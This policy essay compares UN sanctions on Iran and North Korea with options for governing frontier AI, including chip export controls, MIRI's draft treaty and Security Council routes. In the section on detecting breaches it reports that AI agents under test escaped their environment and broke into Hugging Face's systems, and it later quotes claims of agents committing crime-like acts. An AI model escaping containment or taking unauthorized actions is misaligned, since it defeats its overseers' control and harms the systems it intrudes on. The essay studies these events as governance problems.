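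North Korea has since found other sources of money. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That is more than half of the country's recorded export earnings in 2016. Russia also provides fuel and military technology in return for shells, missiles and soldiers.

North Korea's weapons program kept growing under sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the country's arsenal at 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018. Its 2026 estimate is 60, up from 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. SIPRI has changed its method since 2018, so the 2018 figure isn't strictly comparable, but the arsenal has clearly grown. In 2023 North Korea also flew its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which crews can hide more easily and launch faster than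 the older liquid-fuel ones.

The sanctions have become a weaker signal to other governments. The Council adopted all ten North Korea resolutions unanimously, so its message was clear until 2017. But in September 2024 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korea's denuclearization a closed issue, and in 2026 Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang. A government thinking of building a bomb could reasonably conclude that the great powers will eventually accept it.

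### The return of the coal trade

North Korea is also selling more coal again. The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five major ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Sanctioned ships made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019.

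It is much harder to tell how much coal these ships carried. The count includes every large cargo ship, and some were probably taking weapons to Russia. It may also include the same ship several times, and it would rise if satellites photographed the ports more often. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, possibly with papers labelling it Russian. That is only a tenth of what China alone imported from North Korea in eight months of 2016.

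The Citizens' Alliance calls the official estimate a bare minimum, because a bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tonnes:

1,500,000 ÷ 39,000 ≈ 38 shiploads

Suppose instead that one in ten of the ships in the images left with a full load of coal:

376 × 39,000 ≈ 14.7 million tonnes

In that case, the trade would have recovered most of the way to its 2016 level. The evidence clearly shows a recovery since 2019, but it could be small or nearly complete.

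The group links the increase to the end of the UN panel in 2024. The timing fits, though the panel never had the power to stop a ship. More likely, Russia's new alliance with North Korea led both to the veto that ended the panel and to easier trade.

### What slowed Iran, and what brought it to a deal

There is better evidence that sanctions constrained Iran. Its engineers had Pakistani drawings for a fast centrifuge with rotors of maraging steel, an export-controlled material. They could not make or buy enough of the steel, so they redesigned the machine around carbon fiber, which was also controlled. They began work on the carbon-fiber version in 2002 but did not install it in large numbers until 2013. Even then, most of Iran's roughly 19,000 centrifuges were of an older, less reliable design. The UN's Iran panel reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical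 items.

Missile work seems to have suffered too. Iran apparently stopped flight tests of the Sajjil, a solid-fuel missile, for several years after 2011, and analysts at the time suspected a shortage of propellant ingredients.

But when the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, Iran had only a few hundred centrifuges. It installed nearly all the rest under sanctions, so the controls reduced the quality of its machines more than their number.

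The pressure that preceded the 2015 deal came mostly from outside the UN, whose Security Council had not banned any trade in Iranian oil. In late 2011 and 2012, the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for Iran's oil, the European Union stopped buying the oil, and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. Iran's economy shrank by more than 5% in 2012, and the rial lost over half its value against the dollar.

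The UN measures still helped make this pressure possible. In the preamble to resolution 1929, the Security Council noted a potential connection between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, which gave other governments a reason to target that revenue. Biersteker and Hudáková observe that many countries read the Council's calls for "vigilance" as encouragement to impose more sanctions of their own. A European ban on Iranian oil would have been harder to defend if the Council had never condemned the nuclear program.

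The United States also changed its offer, accepting that Iran could keep a limited enrichment program. Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. That was a large result for any sanctions policy, though the terms were much better for Iran than the Council's demand that it suspend enrichment.

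The United States later tried similar pressure without the offer. It left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, restored its sanctions and again cut Iran's oil exports to well below 1 million barrels a day. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's enrichment limits in 2019. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021 and had 440.9 kilograms at that level by June 2025.

Sanctions severely damaged Iran's economy both times, so economic damage cannot explain the different outcomes. From 2013 to 2015, Iran could get relief by accepting limits on its nuclear program alone. In 2018, the United States made a dozen broad demands of Iran, which had been complying with the deal and had little reason to trust a second promise of relief. This fits Biersteker and van Bergeijk's finding that targets are more likely to accept narrow demands than broad ones.

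### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how the two programs would have developed without sanctions. Around 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Assassins also killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. Sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own engineering mistakes all slowed its centrifuge program, and nobody can reliably determine how much of the delay each caused.

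Comparing many countries doesn't solve the problem, because the Council tends to impose sanctions on the governments that are hardest to influence. Governments that give in to a threat of sanctions don't appear in the data. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threats work better than sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions probably understates how well the policy works.

Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders could later check what sanctions had achieved. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and never restarted it. Sanctions and inspections had constrained Iraq far more than most governments believed. But those sanctions covered nearly all trade and harmed civilians so badly that the UN Security Council turned to targeted sanctions instead.

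Governments also have to weigh a low success rate against the alternatives. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium. A war to disarm North Korea could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Sanctions that only delay a program may still be the best choice, as long as governments use the delay.

### US chip controls and China

The closest evidence for AI comes from the American controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. They are meant to constrain China and include no demand that Beijing could meet to have them lifted. Tang and Tran argue that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or just shape the conditions in which it develops. This makes the controls hard to judge, since they could slow China's progress without capping its capability.

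China has much less computing power than the United States. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide theirs, so the true shares could be quite different.

The gap between the two countries' models is smaller. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. A rough calculation shows how short that is. With a fifth of the compute, a developer needs methods that are five times as efficient to get the same result. If the compute needed halves every eight months, this takes about 2.3 halvings:

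2.3 × 8 ≈ 18 months

Several things could explain why the actual lag was less than half as long. Chinese companies rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, and the 15% doesn't fully count these chips. They can concentrate their chips on a few large training runs. They also learn from published American research and can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which hardware controls don't restrict.

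China's factories have not made up the shortfall. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, though some outside estimates were several times higher. Tang and Tran cite an estimate for 2026 that implies fewer than 500,000 Chinese chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. Huawei also relied on foreign production for some of its earlier chips. TSMC had reportedly made more than two million processors for it through an intermediary.

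### Whether the controls bought time

People at Chinese AI companies, who have a direct interest in beating the controls, have described them as a serious obstacle. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. Lin explained that American companies could devote large amounts of compute to new research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

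By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that although the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, they will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling is widespread and developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

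DeepSeek did not show that a developer can do without advanced chips, because it trained its model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s. Like the A800, the H800 complied with the 2022 rule by exchanging data more slowly, but it was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in training. DeepSeek's success showed that the first version of the rule was badly written and that the company's engineers were very good.

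Better algorithms don't necessarily close the gap between China and the United States, because American developers can use them too and, with five times the compute, can get more out of them. But they do let China reach any fixed level of capability sooner, which matters much more if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model than if it is to stay ahead of China.

### Whether they sped up substitution

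Critics also argue that the controls pushed China to replace American technology faster than it otherwise would have. Beijing reportedly requires some buyers of foreign chips to get 70% of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and it has warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a kind that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips. If China succeeds in making such machines, the United States and its allies will lose their best means of pressure. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on sales may shorten the time that China depends on American chips.

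China began building up its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE in 2018 showed how vulnerable Chinese companies were. The controls guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products. This very likely sped up the effort, but nobody knows by how much.

The January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales partly tested whether the controls were the main reason for China's policy. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened it. Tang and Tran saw no sign of this a month later and expected Beijing to use the H200s as a stopgap while its own industry grew. A month is a short time, but Beijing also had good reason not to change course, since Washington could ban the chips again. Lifting the controls can't easily reverse the substitution, although some of it probably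 wouldn't have happened without them.

Both sides may be right over different periods. China had less compute in 2025 than it would have had without the controls, but it may have a stronger chip industry in 2035 because of them. Whether the early reduction is worth that later risk depends on when the most dangerous systems are built and what governments do before then. If Chinese models lagged American ones by seven months, governments would have little time after an American developer built a dangerous model to prepare for a Chinese equivalent.

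## Why the model assumes a treaty and an isolated target

The United States needed nobody's permission to stop selling advanced chips to China. UN sanctions on an AI program are a different matter, because the two countries with the leading AI developers can both veto them. The veto is the most obvious part of a broader objection to using Iran and North Korea as a model:

1. The Council sanctioned Iran and North Korea under unusual conditions. The NPT had already defined what a state must not do, the IAEA could find and report a breach, and no permanent member valued either weapons program enough to veto the sanctions.
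2. No treaty limits AI development, so a government that allows a dangerous training run breaks no promise.
3. No agency has the right to inspect AI developers, so nobody could establish a breach.
4. The most advanced AI programs belong to American and Chinese companies, whose governments would veto any sanctions on them.
5. The Council therefore cannot repeat what it did in 2006, least of all against the developers most likely to build a dangerous system.

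The argument works only if the UN Security Council needed all of these conditions. Its record suggests that it can partly do without a treaty and an inspection agency, but that it needs its permanent members' consent.

### Two referrals of Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 and again in September 2026. In 2006, 27 of the board's 35 members, including Russia and China, voted for the referral. That July, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions.

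On September 9, 2026, 23 members of the IAEA board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council a second time. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight members abstained and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran, Russia and China declared the same day that the decision had no legal basis. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers a Council response unlikely. Within eight days, Russia and China had opposed reviving the 1737 Committee and vetoed an extension of the Iran panel's mandate.

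The treaty and the agency were the same in both years, and the danger was arguably greater in 2026. The IAEA's director general had warned that Iran's uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs, and inspectors no longer knew where it was. But Russia and China now protected Iran, which was enough to stop the process.

The comparison is imperfect because Iran also had a better excuse in 2026. Its ambassador told the board that safe access to the sites Israel and the United States had bombed was "materially impossible". Its foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on those attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Even so, a government that sided with Iran for other reasons could have used almost any excuse.

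Enforcement was also slow in both cases. The IAEA's board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the first sanctions followed 15 months later. The board made a new finding in June 2025 and took 15 months just to refer the case. A training run at MIRI's proposed limit might take only weeks.

### Whether the Council needs a treaty

North Korea is the usual counterexample, because it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT almost four years before resolution 1718. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea had given notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, so in 2003 it claimed it needed only one more day. Governments never agreed whether it had left.

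The Security Council didn't need to settle whether North Korea was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions either way and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The treaty still mattered because the Council used it as the standard that North Korea had to return to.

Missiles are a better counterexample, because no treaty forbids countries to build ballistic missiles and the MTCR only coordinates export controls. The Security Council still ordered North Korea to suspend its missile program in resolution 1718. Similarly, the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, as Japan and Brazil do, but the Council ordered Iran to stop in resolution 1737. The Council can therefore define the prohibited conduct itself, as long as it finds a threat to the peace. A single paragraph in a resolution on AI could ban training runs above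 a certain size.

But the Council may be less willing to punish a government that never promised to forgo nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had not joined the NPT when they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Council condemned the tests in resolution 1172 but did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Ten years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export condition. Both countries also had powerful friends, so the lack of a promise only partly explains how they were treated.

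### A rule for every country

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, is the best precedent for acting before anyone has done anything wrong. India objected that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for the whole world. A similar resolution on AI could order every government to license large training runs, protect model weights from theft and keep a register of chips.

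An AI resolution modeled on resolution 1540 would need a different definition of a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 defines one as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Leading AI developers are private companies that work with their governments' permission, so the same definition would not cover them. That definition probably also helps explain why the permanent members accepted resolution 1540, which did not require them to give up any of their own weapons.

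Resolution 1540 is more useful against people who misuse AI. It covers technology on national control lists that could help someone design a biological weapon. If a government added AI models with that ability to its list, it could argue that the resolution already required other states to keep them from terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The lack of a treaty is therefore a weaker objection to rules on misuse than to rules on AI systems that escape human control, which no treaty mentions.

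### Who would find a breach

The UN Security Council has acted without inspectors before. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, but the Council could still respond to the country's 2006 nuclear test, because North Korea announced the test and foreign seismographs detected it.

An AI program may become visible only when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The UN's scientific panel on AI then described the incident in a brief.

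The evidence was much more detailed than the IAEA usually has, but no state had broken an international rule on AI, so there was nothing to refer to the Council. The scientific panel can explain such an incident but has no right to enter a data center. The Council is also poorly suited to these cases because, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation points out, it was designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. When an AI agent disobeys its developer, it isn't obvious whether any government is responsible.

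A resolution could solve part of this problem by making each state responsible for the developers on its territory. It would still need inspectors to find violations that the developers did not disclose.

### Whether an isolated target could appear

The United States and China won't sanction themselves, but they might agree on limits and then want to enforce them on others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. That competitor could then be as isolated as North Korea was in 2006.

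Rivals have worked together this way before. In August 1977, Soviet officials told the United States that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and diplomatic pressure from both sides of the Cold War led South Africa to abandon the test. By then, the two superpowers had also agreed on the NPT while keeping thousands of their own warheads.

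An agreement between the United States and China would still leave three other countries with vetoes on the UN Security Council. Russia could protect a holdout or become one, and Britain and France could shield their own companies. A target can also stop being isolated, as North Korea did when Russia, which had voted for all ten resolutions against it, needed its shells. A country with good AI researchers or spare electricity could become valuable to a permanent member much faster than North Korea did.

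The objection therefore holds for the American and Chinese programs as long as those governments want to continue them. For other countries, whether it holds depends on what those two governments do first.

### What governments said in 2026

On September 23, 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, invited Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice.

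The governments' positions below come from 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| France | AI makes expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get, so it concerns the Council; states should write common rules within the UN |
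| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| China | AI should be a shared asset, not a tool of "digital hegemony"; companies should accept public oversight |
| Russia | Humans must stay in control of AI, but each state should decide how; governments should negotiate by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and guard better against accidents |
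| Liberia | A technology that affects war and sovereignty falls within the Council's purview |

The American position rules out binding limits for now. Russia's would too, because a Chapter VII resolution would override the national decisions that Russia wants to protect. China sounded more open to international rules, but it mainly complained about a few powers dominating AI, and it would probably object to a US-led chip embargo for the same reason.

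The Council has not agreed that it should deal with AI. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a statement on AI and international security that took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role.

In one small sign of cooperation that same week, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal doesn't limit what either country may build, but sharing information about accidents could help the two governments reach a common view of the danger.

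In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council on November 24 that the framework should have independent oversight and common methods for checking risks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to negotiate it.

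Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when it presides over the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus and cannot bind anyone. The compact could still provide one thing the NPT gave the Security Council, a public standard that a government has accepted and can be accused of breaking.

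### Three routes

Governments could try to restrict dangerous AI programs in at least three ways.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it could restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council sanctions a named program | Nine Council members, with no veto | A country that no permanent member protects | Cannot touch American or Chinese developers |
| The major powers agree first, then the Council binds the rest | The United States and China, then the other permanent members and at least four elected ones | Every country | Neither leading power wants it yet |
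| A coalition acts without the Council | The main chip suppliers, preferably with China | Countries that need the coalition's chips | Outsiders have no duty to help |

Sanctions on a named AI program would be the fastest option if the Security Council agreed, since the Council took only five days to impose sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test. But the easiest target would again be North Korea, and Resolution 2397 already bars it from importing AI hardware.

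Any other target would object that the Council had forbidden something American and Chinese companies do every day on a larger scale. The Council could justify sanctions on Iran because Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for 18 years, but it would have no such justification for sanctioning a country that had broken no rule on AI. Sanctions on a single program would therefore be much harder to defend unless the leading powers had accepted limits themselves.

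### If the major powers agree first

MIRI's draft agreement is the most developed version of this route. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, though they could add members. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, but either country could veto its decisions.

The Executive Council would be small so that it could act quickly. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council ordered a surprise inspection, inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. This would be far faster than the IAEA's procedure, but both council members, the United States and China, would have to consent to an inspection, so either could block one at a data center in its own country.

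The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same limits but distributes power differently.

| | MIRI's agreement | Draft treaty on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members |
| Surprise inspections | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Budget | Executive Council members pay | All members pay |
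| Amendments | Executive Council decides by consensus | Any member can block |

Under the treaty on the book's website, neither leading power could block an inspection alone. This would make it possible to inspect those powers, but it would also make them less likely to sign. MIRI's version seems easier to negotiate but would depend on the two countries watching each other, so it lets both run their own verification programs and requires the technical body to share all its information with them.

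MIRI suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The incidents deal of September 2026 would fit into the early stages.

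### Countries that stay out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would treat countries outside it more harshly than the NPT does:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them.
- Members would also need approval to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops.
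- They could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, though the coalition might later ban that too.
- If they tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans, then with cyberattacks or airstrikes as a last resort.

The controls on ordinary chips would give almost every country a strong reason to join. They would also make the agreement resemble the broad trade bans on North Korea, even for countries with no AI program that just don't want foreign inspectors.

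A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. It would first have to give up its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. That requirement would fix a serious gap in the NPT, which let North Korea keep the reactor at Yongbyon when it announced its withdrawal. MIRI's researchers accept that a determined government might refuse to comply. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, but neither military would accept that easily.

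The Security Council has only a minor role in the draft. Except in emergencies, members should try sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the Council before they use force. If Russia vetoed action, members could still attack.

A larger role for the UN Security Council would solve two legal problems. First, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty could refuse to sell chips to a country outside it, but they could not legally forbid that country to use its own chips. The Council can impose such a ban on every UN member. Second, MIRI's draft justifies preventive attacks as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and most governments don't accept that a data center qualifies. The Council could authorize force under Article 42 instead.

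The United States and China would need to win over Russia, Britain and France to get such a resolution. The draft allows them to offer those three countries seats on the Executive Council, but each new member would also get a veto there. A better offer would be a seat with a vote but no veto, as in the treaty on the book's website.

### If a coalition acts alone

Governments don't need the Security Council's permission to stop their own companies from exporting chips. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, an informal committee that MIRI's researchers cite as a precedent. Its controls covered semiconductors as well as weapons and nuclear materials. CoCom had no treaty, and its main targets included the Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Council.

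CoCom shows that a restriction on supply doesn't require an isolated target, but some companies in member countries evaded it. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and a Norwegian company secretly helped sell the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. A coalition on AI would face the same problem with companies in its own countries, and a worse one with resale hubs that hadn't joined.

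A coalition would be much stronger with China. The United States, China and the other chip suppliers would together control nearly all production, and a Russian veto could not force them to sell. Taiwan could take part through a separate arrangement. It already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it isn't a party to the NPT.

Without China, a coalition would mostly extend the existing American controls. It could keep the best chips from smaller countries, but China could supply some of those countries from its own factories. Neither of the two leading programs would have to stop, and members would have no basis for freezing assets in countries outside the coalition.

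*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes enforcing limits after chips are sold. Chips would need licenses to keep running, and a developer that broke the limits could lose its licenses. Revoking them could disable hardware that an export ban no longer affects, without a vote in the Council. But whoever issued the licenses would gain great power over every buyer, and countries outside the coalition would have a strong reason to build chips that don't need them.

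### States without advanced AI

Most countries have no leading AI developers and make no advanced chips, but any of these routes would restrict what they could buy or build. Guterres told the Council in November that most states, including many developing countries, have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures. Developing countries repeatedly said at the Council's September 2025 debate that they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center.

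States asked to give up dangerous AI programs have reason to distrust a bargain modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The five nuclear powers promised disarmament talks but accepted no deadline for them, and all five still have nuclear weapons. India refused to join partly because the treaty gave those states a permanent privilege.

MIRI's agreement is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. But both countries could keep using the models they already had, so a freeze would preserve much of their lead. In mid-2025, MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above its proposed training limit. Many have open weights that anyone can download, but most of the others belong to American and Chinese companies.

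The rules for medium-sized training runs are even more unequal. Before any such run, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data center and approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil could lose a medical project because Washington and Beijing were quarreling about something else. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, but the Executive Council could veto those as well. Under the treaty on the book's website, an international agency would review the run, and the university could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

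A good reply to the fairness objection is that countries without AI developers would also suffer if an AI system escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic. They gain less from the competition between American and Chinese companies than those companies do, so they may have the strongest interest in limiting it. This doesn't justify every rule in MIRI's draft. MIRI's researchers also suggest sharing resources so that countries can benefit from AI without building their own programs. A guaranteed supply of monitored computing power would make that offer more credible, especially for hospitals and universities.

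The United States and China would have a practical reason to make these concessions if they wanted a Council resolution. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members voted for it, four of the ten elected members would have to as well. Seven elected members could therefore block it by abstaining.
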